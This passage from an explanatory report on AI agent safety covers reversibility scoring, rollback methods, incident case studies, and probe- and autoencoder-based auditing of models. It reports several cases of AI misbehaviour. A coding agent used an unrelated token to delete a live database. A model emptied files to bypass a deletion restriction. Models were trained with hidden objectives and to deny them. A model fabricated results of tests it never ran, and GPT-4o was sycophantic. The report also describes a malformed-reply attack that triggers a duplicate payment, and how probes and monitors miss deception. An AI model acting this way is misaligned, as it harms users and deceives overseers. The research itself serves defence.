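- An action that is reversible under a condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating action scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for a cost such as a cancellation fee.
- Using up something irreplaceable or causing an effect outside the system scores 0.

The sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

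φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in the sequence π

The software blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. If the retailer entered a charge-back with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the refund would score 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855 and go ahead, while the email would score 0 and be blocked.

Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six mostly small models. POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Airline scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models but fell for the two stronger ones. Retail scores fell for five of the six models, by up to 0.24. In the retail tasks, the software treated returns and exchanges as outside effects and blocked them, although customers may well have wanted them.

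The airline gains do not show that the search helped. The airline list contained no exact inverses, so when Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses, the software refused almost every change. It still improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in the same tests. Weaker agents may have made so many wrong changes that refusing them all was an improvement. The scores also measure completed tasks, not harm prevented, and the software never ran the undo sequences to see if they worked.

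### Leaks, deletions, closed tabs and long sequences

Both methods correctly treat the misdirected email as irreversible. But they would treat a correct refund confirmation the same way, so the retailer would have to approve every email or distinguish the two by checking whether the order history belongs to the recipient. The retailer could also have its mail server hold messages for ten minutes. The retailer could then cancel the misdirected email before customer 204 received it, while the third condition still held.

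The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because only Railway could recover the data. It was therefore R3 for PocketOS, and would have been R4 if no copy had existed. With the new 48-hour delay, customers can restore the data themselves, but deleting a live database would arguably remain R3 because it interrupts service. POLAR could treat the delay as a condition for reversibility, but whoever wrote the entry would have to remember to count the outage as a loss.

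Closing a browser tab can destroy an unsaved draft. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening a closed tab recovered text from a plain text box in their Chromium and Firefox tests but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text from a rich editor, which allows formatting, but recovered text when the page had saved each change locally. The registry rates closing a tab as R3, and the reviewer rated closing the browser as R4, but neither label fits every case. POLAR would need information about how the page stores drafts, which its list of tools and current data might not include.

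The hardest case is a series of steps that each look harmless. Suppose an agent copies the retailer's order records to a backup, deletes the originals and later deletes old backups to save space. The first deletion can be undone while the backup exists. The second destroys the only remaining copy, although a fixed label for "delete old backup" might rate it as minor. The session guard that Waghmare and Sufi tested checks for leaks, not lost backups. POLAR would catch the second deletion only if its entry for that action required another copy to exist. POLAR's scoring can also miss gradual losses, because ten undo steps that each score 0.85 still score 0.85 together. It adds up the losses only to choose between undo sequences that have already passed.

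Even reading can remove an option, as when opening a single-use link makes it expire. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested whether models notice this in an artificial world where an agent can travel back in time once, but cannot change anything it has already read. In a quarter to three quarters of runs, four of the five models read a record that locked the fact they needed to change. For three of them, a reminder attached to every record prevented most of these mistakes, while a single reminder in the rules prevented only a third to a half. A retailer should therefore not rely on one general instruction to "avoid irreversible actions". In the backup example, it could deny the agent permission to delete backups.

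## Rollback: restoring state after a mistake

The effects of a reversible action last until someone reverses it. In deployed AI systems, rollback takes three main forms. Restoring a checkpoint returns an agent, a database or a set of files to a saved state. Compensating actions, such as paying a refund, offset what an agent has already done elsewhere. Withdrawing a model version puts an earlier model back into service.

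| Operation | What it changes back | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a checkpoint | The agent's transcript and notes, or the saved data | Payments, emails and other effects outside the saved state |
| Running compensating actions | Balances, stock counts, bookings | The record of both actions; anything people have already read |
| Withdrawing a model version | How the system responds from now on | Everything the withdrawn version did |

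Much of the trouble with rollback comes from the right-hand column.

### Checkpoints

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the software must resend any earlier text that the next call depends on. An agent's checkpoint can therefore be small, often little more than the transcript so far and any notes the agent has kept. The software restores a checkpoint by discarding everything after the saved point and calling the model again. Operators use checkpoints to recover from crashes and to try a different approach when a run has gone wrong.

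At the retailer, the employee could rewind the returns agent to the moment after its customer search and add "the right customer is number 118". The agent would continue as if it had never paid customer 204. But customer 204 would still have the 134 euros, and the agent would no longer have a record of the payment.

Restoring a database or folder from a checkpoint recovers the data, but it can also erase what colleagues have added since the checkpoint was made. It works best when one organisation controls everything that has to be restored. For example, a retailer can't undo a refund by restoring its own files, because the refund also involves a payment company, a warehouse and a customer.

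### Sagas

Database engineers faced this problem long before there were AI agents. An ordinary database transaction is all-or-nothing: the changes become permanent together or not at all. That is impractical when the steps run at several companies, none of which will lock its records while it waits for the others. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga as an alternative, which Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply to AI agents. Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, but it has a compensating action prepared in advance. Steps T₁ to Tₙ have compensations C₁ to Cₙ. If step Tₖ fails, the software runs

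Cₖ₋₁, Cₖ₋₂, …, C₁

The sequence starts at k − 1 because each step must be all-or-nothing, so a failed step leaves nothing to undo. It runs backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Suppose the retailer handles a return in three steps:

| k | Step Tₖ | Compensation Cₖ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund 134 euros | Charge back 134 euros |
| 2 | Add one coat to the stock count | Subtract one coat |
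| 3 | Email a confirmation to the customer | None |

If the stock system rejects T₂, the software runs C₁ and takes the money back. If the mail server rejects T₃, the software runs C₂ and then C₁, though a sensible retailer would first try sending the email again. No compensation can fully undo a sent email, so the email belongs at the end, after every step that might fail. If it came first and the refund then failed, the customer would have confirmation of a refund she never received.

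Because each step takes effect immediately, other people can act on it before the software compensates. A shopper might buy the returned coat after T₂, and C₂ would then subtract a coat that the shop no longer has. A compensation can also fail, for instance if the customer has closed her bank account, and then a person has to take over.

For AI agents, the larger weakness is that compensation starts only after a reported failure. In the retailer's original mistake, the payment and the email both went through without an error, so a saga would have finished normally and left the money in the wrong account. The retailer would also need to check the result, for example by comparing the payee with the name and customer number on the return form.

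### Agent systems that can undo their actions

Few researchers have worked on rollback for AI agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions or other state between tasks. Only 27 had a rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 could only revert an agent's own memory or compensate for a half-finished workflow. Systems that could undo an outside effect, such as a payment, were even rarer. The survey covers research literature and is not presented as exhaustive, so its counts are weak evidence about commercial products.

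An early design is GoEX, which Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, built to run actions that a language model proposes. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will produce it. GoEX therefore lets the agent act and gives the user a way to undo the result. For databases and files, it offers two methods:

- The model writes a reverse operation alongside the original one, and the software can try out the pair on a small copy or mock-up first.
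- The software relies on versioning. A database holds the change open until the user confirms it, or Git keeps the earlier files.

Versioning can guarantee that a database returns to its earlier state, but other users may have to wait until the change is confirmed. A reverse operation written by the model avoids the wait but may be wrong. For web services, GoEX keeps a table of actions and their reverses, and records whether each reverse worked. The model should therefore get the reverse of a given action wrong at most once, which is reasonable for a chat message but less so for a large payment.

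An email can't be unsent after a short time, so GoEX falls back on what Patil and colleagues call damage confinement, in which the user limits what the agent can reach, for example by letting it read emails but not send them. Patil and colleagues show that developers can assemble such a system from ordinary software, but they report no measurements, including of how often its undo succeeds.

SagaLLM applies sagas to teams of agents. It adds separate agents that check results, and a record of which steps depend on which others. Chang and Geng illustrate it with a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne that needs five bookings. If the fourth booking, a hotel in Cologne, fails, the software can cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the outward flight in that order, paying any cancellation fees.

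Chang and Geng's experiments used four scheduling puzzles, such as getting a family to Thanksgiving dinner after one member's flight is delayed by three hours. Without SagaLLM, the language models they tried often lost track of what had already happened. In one puzzle, after a traffic alert at 1:00 pm, DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to an airport he had already reached at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps an external log of completed actions, which should prevent this kind of mistake. But Chang and Geng discuss the puzzles case by case and give no success rates, and OpenAI's o1 found a workable schedule after the same alert without SagaLLM. The puzzles are also weak evidence for SagaLLM's compensation scheme, because they involved revising timetables, not cancelling bookings or recovering money.

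### STRATUS and the value of a second attempt

There is better evidence from cloud computing, where Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a team of agents that repairs faults in running systems. STRATUS gives each state s of the system a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments and |L| the number of unhealthy machines, while the w's are positive weights. Before each repair, STRATUS records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and keeps the result only if the system has not crashed and

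μ(after) ≤ μ(before)

STRATUS compares severity only at the start and end of a repair, which allows for repairs that make things worse before they make them better. If severity ends higher than it started, STRATUS undoes the repair's commands, starting with the latest. In one of the paper's examples, a repair raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps it. In another, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS returns the system to the state where severity was 15.

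Rollback in STRATUS depends on every command having an undo. STRATUS rejects commands that lack one or replaces them with recoverable ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Only one agent at a time may change the system.

Chen and colleagues ran STRATUS with GPT-4o, now an old model, on 13 repair problems from the AIOpsLab benchmark. They also ran versions without undo and without retries.

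| Version | Problems solved (of 13) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Retry from wherever the last attempt ended | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Undo, then retry | 9 | 812 seconds |

Retrying alone barely helped, because failed repairs left the system in a state where later attempts seldom succeeded. The sample is small, but the gap between three and nine is good evidence that rollback can make an agent more capable as well as safer.

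STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems on a second benchmark, ITBench, but that result is less convincing. In eight of those problems, it relied on restarting the failed components, which worked only because the benchmark's artificial faults, unlike a real misconfiguration, did not survive a restart.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity, as the other agents observe it between repairs, never rises above its starting level. The proof assumes an exact undo, which they acknowledge is hard to achieve for applications that interact with the outside world. The proof also doesn't cover the time during a repair. If severity climbs to 30 before STRATUS restores it to 15, customers using the service in the meantime experience the worse state. A harm that triggers no alert, such as the loss of one customer's records, would not affect the severity score.

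Evidence from live systems is harder to assess. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, classifies the STRATUS results as benchmark evidence. It found reports of production use for four other systems of operations agents, but each report comes from the company that built the system, and nobody has independently replicated the results.

### Why restoring an agent does not restore the world

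STRATUS restores the system that its agents work on, but most agent software restores only the agent. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how restoring only the agent can go wrong. In its example, a user asks an agent to transfer 500 dollars to Bob. The agent makes up a unique reference for the transfer, and the bank pays. The agent then contacts a service to confirm the receipt. Bob controls that service, and it sends back a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent now has no record of having paid, so it makes the transfer again with a new reference. The bank treats this as a new transaction, and Bob ends up with 1,000 dollars.

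The reference should have prevented this. If a connection fails and a program repeats its request with the same reference, the bank can recognise the repeat and avoid paying twice. A conventional program can be made to repeat a request exactly, but a language model composes the request again, and tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change its output even when the operator has set randomness to zero.

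Zheng and colleagues tested whether restoring an agent to a checkpoint could make it repeat a payment. They used a simulated bank and the coding agent Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B. All 10 runs that went back to a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. They placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the result shows that the fault can occur, but not how often it does in practice. They also found reports of related problems, including repeated emails and charges, in 12 agent frameworks and coding tools. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

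Restoring an agent can also bring back an approval it has already used. Suppose a manager issues a single-use approval for deleting one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval arrived and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The agent holds the approval again and has no record of using it. In the experiment, both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the service checked only the approval's signature. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. The retailer's payment service should likewise keep its own list, stored where rewinding the agent cannot change it.

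For duplicate payments, Zheng and colleagues propose a program, also called ACRFence, that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log:

- If the call is the same apart from details such as the reference or the time, ACRFence returns the earlier result without paying again.
- If the recipient or the amount has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run.
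- If the call reuses a spent approval, it warns the agent before the call goes out.

They have not built this program and note that the comparing model could make mistakes or be fooled by an attacker. For refunds, the retailer's software could more simply derive the reference from the number on the return form, so a second refund for the same coat would carry the same reference whatever the model wrote.

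### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a car rental software company. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the company's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the hosting company.

The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine job in staging, the company's test environment, when it found mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. When he asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's later account of its reasons is weak evidence, but this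 one is consistent with what happened.

Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab responds that Railway offered narrower tokens but did not make the choice obvious, so the token in this case gave access to the whole account. The ordinary tokens he lists are limited by workspace, project or environment, not by type of operation. A token restricted to staging might have prevented the deletion, but none of the ordinary tokens could have been limited to domain changes.

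The backups seemed to disappear with the database. Crane blames Railway for keeping them in the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab explains that the old interface the agent used also deleted the backups' entries, so they looked unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway kept separate disaster copies at another site, and it now delays deleting backups too. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab makes clear which copy Railway used for the recovery.

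Until then, PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup. Crane restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as customers arrived to collect cars. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

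On Sunday, Crane announced that the data was back. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies said the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive got involved. For most of the outage, therefore, PocketOS did not know that a usable copy existed. A practice restore beforehand would probably have revealed the copy. The delay also made the recovery harder, because any bookings clients had re-entered over the weekend would have to be merged with the recovered data.

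### When rollback makes things worse: Knight Capital

PocketOS recovered because somebody had kept a good backup. But rolling back can also do damage if people restore only part of a system. The clearest example predates AI agents and involves conventional trading software.

In late July 2012, the American broker Knight Capital began installing new code, in stages, on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock market. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* that a technician had failed to copy the code to one of them. That server still contained a trading function that Knight had stopped using years before. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on this function, so on 1 August, orders carrying the signal activated the old function on that server.

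The old function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, so the function no longer received the count and kept sending orders.

Knight's staff looked for the cause while the market was open. In one attempt to fix the problem, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working correctly. Customers' orders still carried the signal, so those seven servers began to run the old function, as the eighth was already doing.

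While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares. It lost more than $460 million and later paid $12 million to settle the regulator's charges, Courthouse News reported.

The rollback returned each of the seven servers to code that had once been safe, but the incoming orders had changed. The duplicate transfer to Bob has the same cause, because restoring the agent to a point before the payment did not reverse the payment at the bank. Before restoring anything, an operator should therefore stop new work from coming in and check what the older version will receive. Knight could have halted its order system first, which would have cost it some business but limited its losses.

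### Withdrawing a model version

Withdrawing a model is technically simpler in one respect, because a model version is a fixed set of numbers. A provider that has kept the old version can send users' requests to it again without merging any data. The change reaches everyone who uses the service, so it is a powerful way to correct a fault in the model itself.

OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update, released on 25 April, had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's tests before release had not prevented this. Users complained about excessive praise, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise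 safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

OpenAI began the reversal on 28 April. The next day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The faulty version had been in general use for about three days before the rollback began. That is fast for a service with 500 million users, but long enough for them to have a very large number of conversations.

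Restoring the old model could not change those conversations. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts one in which a user testing ChatGPT pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it supplied. Someone who had the disorder might have acted on the reply, and withdrawing the model would not have told them that the advice was bad.

The limitation matters even more when a model acts through tools. If a faulty update had led the retailer's agent to approve improper refunds for three days, restoring the earlier model would only prevent further ones. The retailer would still have to find the improper refunds and compensate for each one. It could do this if its traces recorded the model version behind each payment. Recording a name such as "GPT-4o" would not be enough, because OpenAI changed the model under that name.

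### Does an easy undo make people careless?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else, such as an insurer, will cover the loss. Rollback could have a similar effect. If an employee can reverse a mistaken refund with one click, she has less reason to check the payee, and the retailer has less reason to fix its customer search. This objection applies especially to GoEX's approach of letting the agent act and checking afterwards.

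There is little direct evidence on whether being able to undo mistakes makes people or AI agents less careful. Agents acted more readily when researchers gave them an undo tool, but the evidence for people is anecdotal. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane told Leib's news organisation, "I thought we were protected". He may have trusted the backups without checking where they were, but one remark cannot show that he would have been more careful without them.

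Insurers expect some moral hazard but still sell insurance. They limit the hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer, excluding certain risks and charging more after repeated claims. The retailer could similarly charge the cost of each rollback to the department that runs the agent, require approval for disclosures and permanent deletions however good the backups are, and bring back approval for any tool whose actions it has had to reverse several times in a month.

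Taking less care over recoverable actions can also be worthwhile. STRATUS solved nine problems instead of two because it could recover from failed attempts. If the retailer's employees spend less time checking refunds that the company can easily charge back, they have more time to check emails that it cannot recall.

The comparison with insurance fails when a mistake harms someone other than the person who relies on the undo. A policyholder pays their own insurance excess, but when PocketOS lost its data, much of the harm fell on car rental companies that had no say in how it used agents or stored its backups. If the retailer charges back a refund that customer 204 has already spent, her account may be overdrawn. The retailer should count such harm when it decides which actions its agents may take without asking, even though the harm will never appear in its own accounts.

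## Inspecting a model's internals

If the returns agent had left the payment program's warning about mismatched names out of its closing message, the retailer could still charge back the money without knowing why the agent omitted it. But before using the agent again, the retailer would want to know whether the model had missed the warning or hidden it. The log would be the same in both cases, and the model's written reasoning may not reflect how it made the decision, so some researchers examine the numbers inside the model instead.

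### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens and passes each one through a series of layers. Each layer produces an activation for each token, a list of often thousands of numbers. The list encodes what the model has computed so far about the token and the text before it, and the next layer takes it as input. Copying activations takes little extra compute because the model already computes them to produce its reply. Interpreting them is hard because a single number rarely has a meaning of its own, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list.

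### Linear probes

The simplest method is a linear probe, which turns an activation h into a score between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The term w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), squeezes any number x into the range from 0 to 1. Building a probe takes four steps:

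1. Collect examples with known labels, such as true and false statements by the model.
2. Run the model on them and save the activations from a chosen layer.
3. Adjust w and b until false statements score high and true ones low.
4. Use separate examples to choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.

In an invented example with a three-number activation h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (1.2, 0.4, −2) and b = −0.5, the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the score is 0.62. With a threshold of 0.9, this statement would pass because its score is below the threshold.

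A real text has many tokens, so the probe also needs a way to combine them. Kramár and colleagues found that the choice of method matters a great deal. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on requests within very long passages of code.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
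| Average over the whole text | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens in a row | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens dilutes a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Using only the highest scores can flag harmless text, since a long text is more likely to contain a token that looks suspicious. The ten-token version avoids both problems, but it still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

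### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate probe raises mostly false alarms if bad actions are rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of bad actions, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and checks a million actions, of which 100 are bad. It raises 95 true alarms. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

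If the software blocked every flagged action, it would stop about 105 harmless actions for each bad one. Having a person check each flagged action for 30 seconds instead would take 84 hours.

A second stage of review helps more if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe. Suppose a language model rereads each flagged action and confirms 90% of the true alarms. The table compares a reviewer that wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms with one that is misled by the same features as the probe and wrongly confirms 20%.

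| | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second stage with different weaknesses | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Second stage with similar weaknesses | 86 | 2,000 | 4% |

In the better case, a person could check the remaining alarms in about an hour and a half, but the two stages together catch 86 of the 100 bad actions rather than 95.

Some evidence suggests that probes and text-reading classifiers have different weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on blocking attempts to get around a model's safety training, reports that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods, sending a prompt to a language model only when the probe's score fell in an uncertain middle range. Sending about 8% of prompts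 gave a lower error rate than either stage alone, although the margins of error were wide. Using the language model selectively saves money, but it means that prompts with very high probe scores are never checked again, so the upper threshold has to be strict if attacks are rare.

### Feature dictionaries

A probe can find only what its builder thought to label. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of patterns, or features, from unlabelled activations. It rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum:

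h ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern the same length as h, each a is how strongly that pattern is present, and c is a constant list of numbers. The dictionary usually has many more patterns than h has numbers. Training penalises both the difference between the rebuilt and original activations and the sum of the a's. The second penalty pushes most of the a's to zero, so only a few patterns, or features, describe each activation. A person or a language model then reads the passages where a feature is most active and names it.

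*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case in which the model proposed emptying some files to get around a restriction on deleting them. As it did so, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active on words such as "dishonest". Anthropic also searched training transcripts automatically for unusually strong feature activity, and found episodes of manipulation and security bypass. The "guilt and shame" label is an interpretation, and the feature may respond to any text about wrongdoing, including news reports about other people's actions.

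A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, produces sentences instead of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method, which uses two language models. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close match. These descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but their errors can be more persuasive. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer examined, so an auditor should confirm a repeated theme by other means.

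### Correlates and causes

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may have learned something that only goes along with falsehood in its training examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates this problem with truth probes trained only on cases where the model answers honestly. In those cases, the true answer is always the answer the model is about to give, so the probe can learn either one. On models that answered falsely, such probes scored close to zero on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, which means they ranked the answers almost exactly backwards. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases scored 1.0, which shows that the information was in the activations and the first probes had learned the wrong pattern.

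To find out whether a pattern affects what the model does, researchers change it while the model runs. They can add a pattern v to the activation, with a strength α, or remove it:

adding: h′ = h + αv

removing: h′ = h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1

The model then continues from h′, and the researchers compare its behaviour with that of an unaltered run. If the retailer's developer had found a pattern for "two customers match", the developer could strengthen it and see whether the agent asked which customer the employee meant. If nothing changed, the pattern might be a by-product of reading two records and play no part in choosing between them.

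Anthropic ran such tests on Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that positive emotions reduced the model's deliberation and increased destructive actions. This is stronger evidence than the guilt feature because it links an internal pattern to a change in behaviour.

A negative result is harder to interpret. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect deceptive arguments, removed the pattern it had found, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. They found about 20 separate patterns that encoded deception in one small model and nearly 100 in larger ones. Even if a model was using all of these patterns, removing one might not change its behaviour because the others remain.

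### Audits of models with hidden objectives

Auditing studies test whether these tools help an investigator who does not know what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective. The result is encouraging, but it concerns a single model, and the same people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

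Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as unfinished texts for the model being tested to complete, and raised success to between 52% and 58%. These tools did not use the model's internals. Tools that did raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with no extra tool.

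Part of the problem was that the agent did not always use the evidence well. Sparse autoencoders helped it find a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one. In another case, where the model cheated on programming tests, the autoencoders identified features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Adding a pattern for honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%, because the altered models often reported faults they did not have. An intervention can therefore change a model's answers to an auditor without making them more accurate.

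Internal tools may still be useful despite these results. The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more capable investigator might learn more from the same evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with natural language autoencoders outperformed the alternatives on another auditing benchmark, and could succeed without the audited model's training data. However, all the models in *AuditBench* acquired their behaviours through narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops throughout a model's training.

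### Telling an error from a lie

A log can establish that a statement was false, but not whether the model represented it as false when making it. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call a statement a knowing falsehood if the model makes it while believing it to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence of belief:

- the text the model has just read clearly establishes the fact;
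- the model states the fact when researchers remove the pressure to deny it;
- the model could not have done well in training without absorbing the fact.

Researchers collected 163,016 transcripts in which the text alone shows whether the model contradicted something it had read. They trained probes on these transcripts, then tested them on others where the text alone does not show this. In one test, two versions of the same model denied having the same hidden goal, and one of them was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so an action log could not have distinguished them. The probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

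The result held for most of the hidden goals the researchers tried, but not all. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models reported, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for a model trained to do badly at maths. A much simpler measure, comparing the probabilities each model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it had answered truthfully, did about as well. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe.

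A few months earlier, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Did you lie?*. They tested two kinds of probe and a classifier based on answer probabilities. When prompts told models to lie, these detectors had a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on lies and on honest statements) of 0.81 to 0.85. On 13 models trained to lie, it fell to between 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and 0.65. Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of the same hidden goals, so their better results suggest that larger and more varied training data, and probes that read several layers and tokens, substantially improved detection. Part of the gap is due to the metrics, because balanced accuracy depends on choosing a good threshold in advance and AUROC does not. But the earlier probes' median AUROC was still only 75%.

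A deeper difficulty is knowing what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs their supposed lies contradicted. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence by reflex. Confirming that it believes otherwise is itself a kind of lie detection, so tests of lie detectors can include only lies that researchers already know how to expose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths model, for example, may not have believed it had the hidden goal when they asked, and the probe's AUROC did rise to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but researchers could offer the same one for a probe that had simply failed.

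A model's beliefs can also depend on context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users of the free version. When asked about this goal, the model denied it to both groups. The probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users, no better than chance. It detected only what was active in the current conversation, so it could miss things the model might do in a different one.

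Even a perfect lie detector could miss problems at the retailer. If the model sincerely believed customer 204 was the right person, there was no lie to detect. If it suppressed the warning, "Refund completed" was misleading but literally true, and Hollinsworth and colleagues do not try to detect misleading truths. A follow-up question such as "Did you leave out anything important?" might lead the model to deny the omission, and a probe could catch that lie.

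### Internal evidence in a release decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, shows how a developer uses such evidence. An AI investigator used a natural language autoencoder to search transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. Another AI step grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

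In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. It could not run code, yet it reported that one version "wins decisively" in its runs. At those words, the autoencoder's descriptions included "never actually ran it in the session" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". The model had made no tool calls, which already proved the report false. The descriptions are further evidence that the model represented the report as invented, which suggests fabrication rather than confusion. They don't prove this, because the autoencoder could have inferred from traces of the conversation that no test had taken place, whether or not the model used that fact in writing its report.

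Other patterns included leaving out a caveat that the model internally treated as important, and representing a user as having approved an action when the user had not. Anthropic found the patterns consistent with those in earlier models, judged that none indicated a significant misalignment concern, and released the model. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low", but attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

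The internal evidence was therefore supplementary. The investigator started from transcripts that already looked worrying, so its findings do not show how often a harmless-looking transcript hides a discrepancy. The activations also came from an early version of the model, and the released version may differ.

### Limits and the best replies to them

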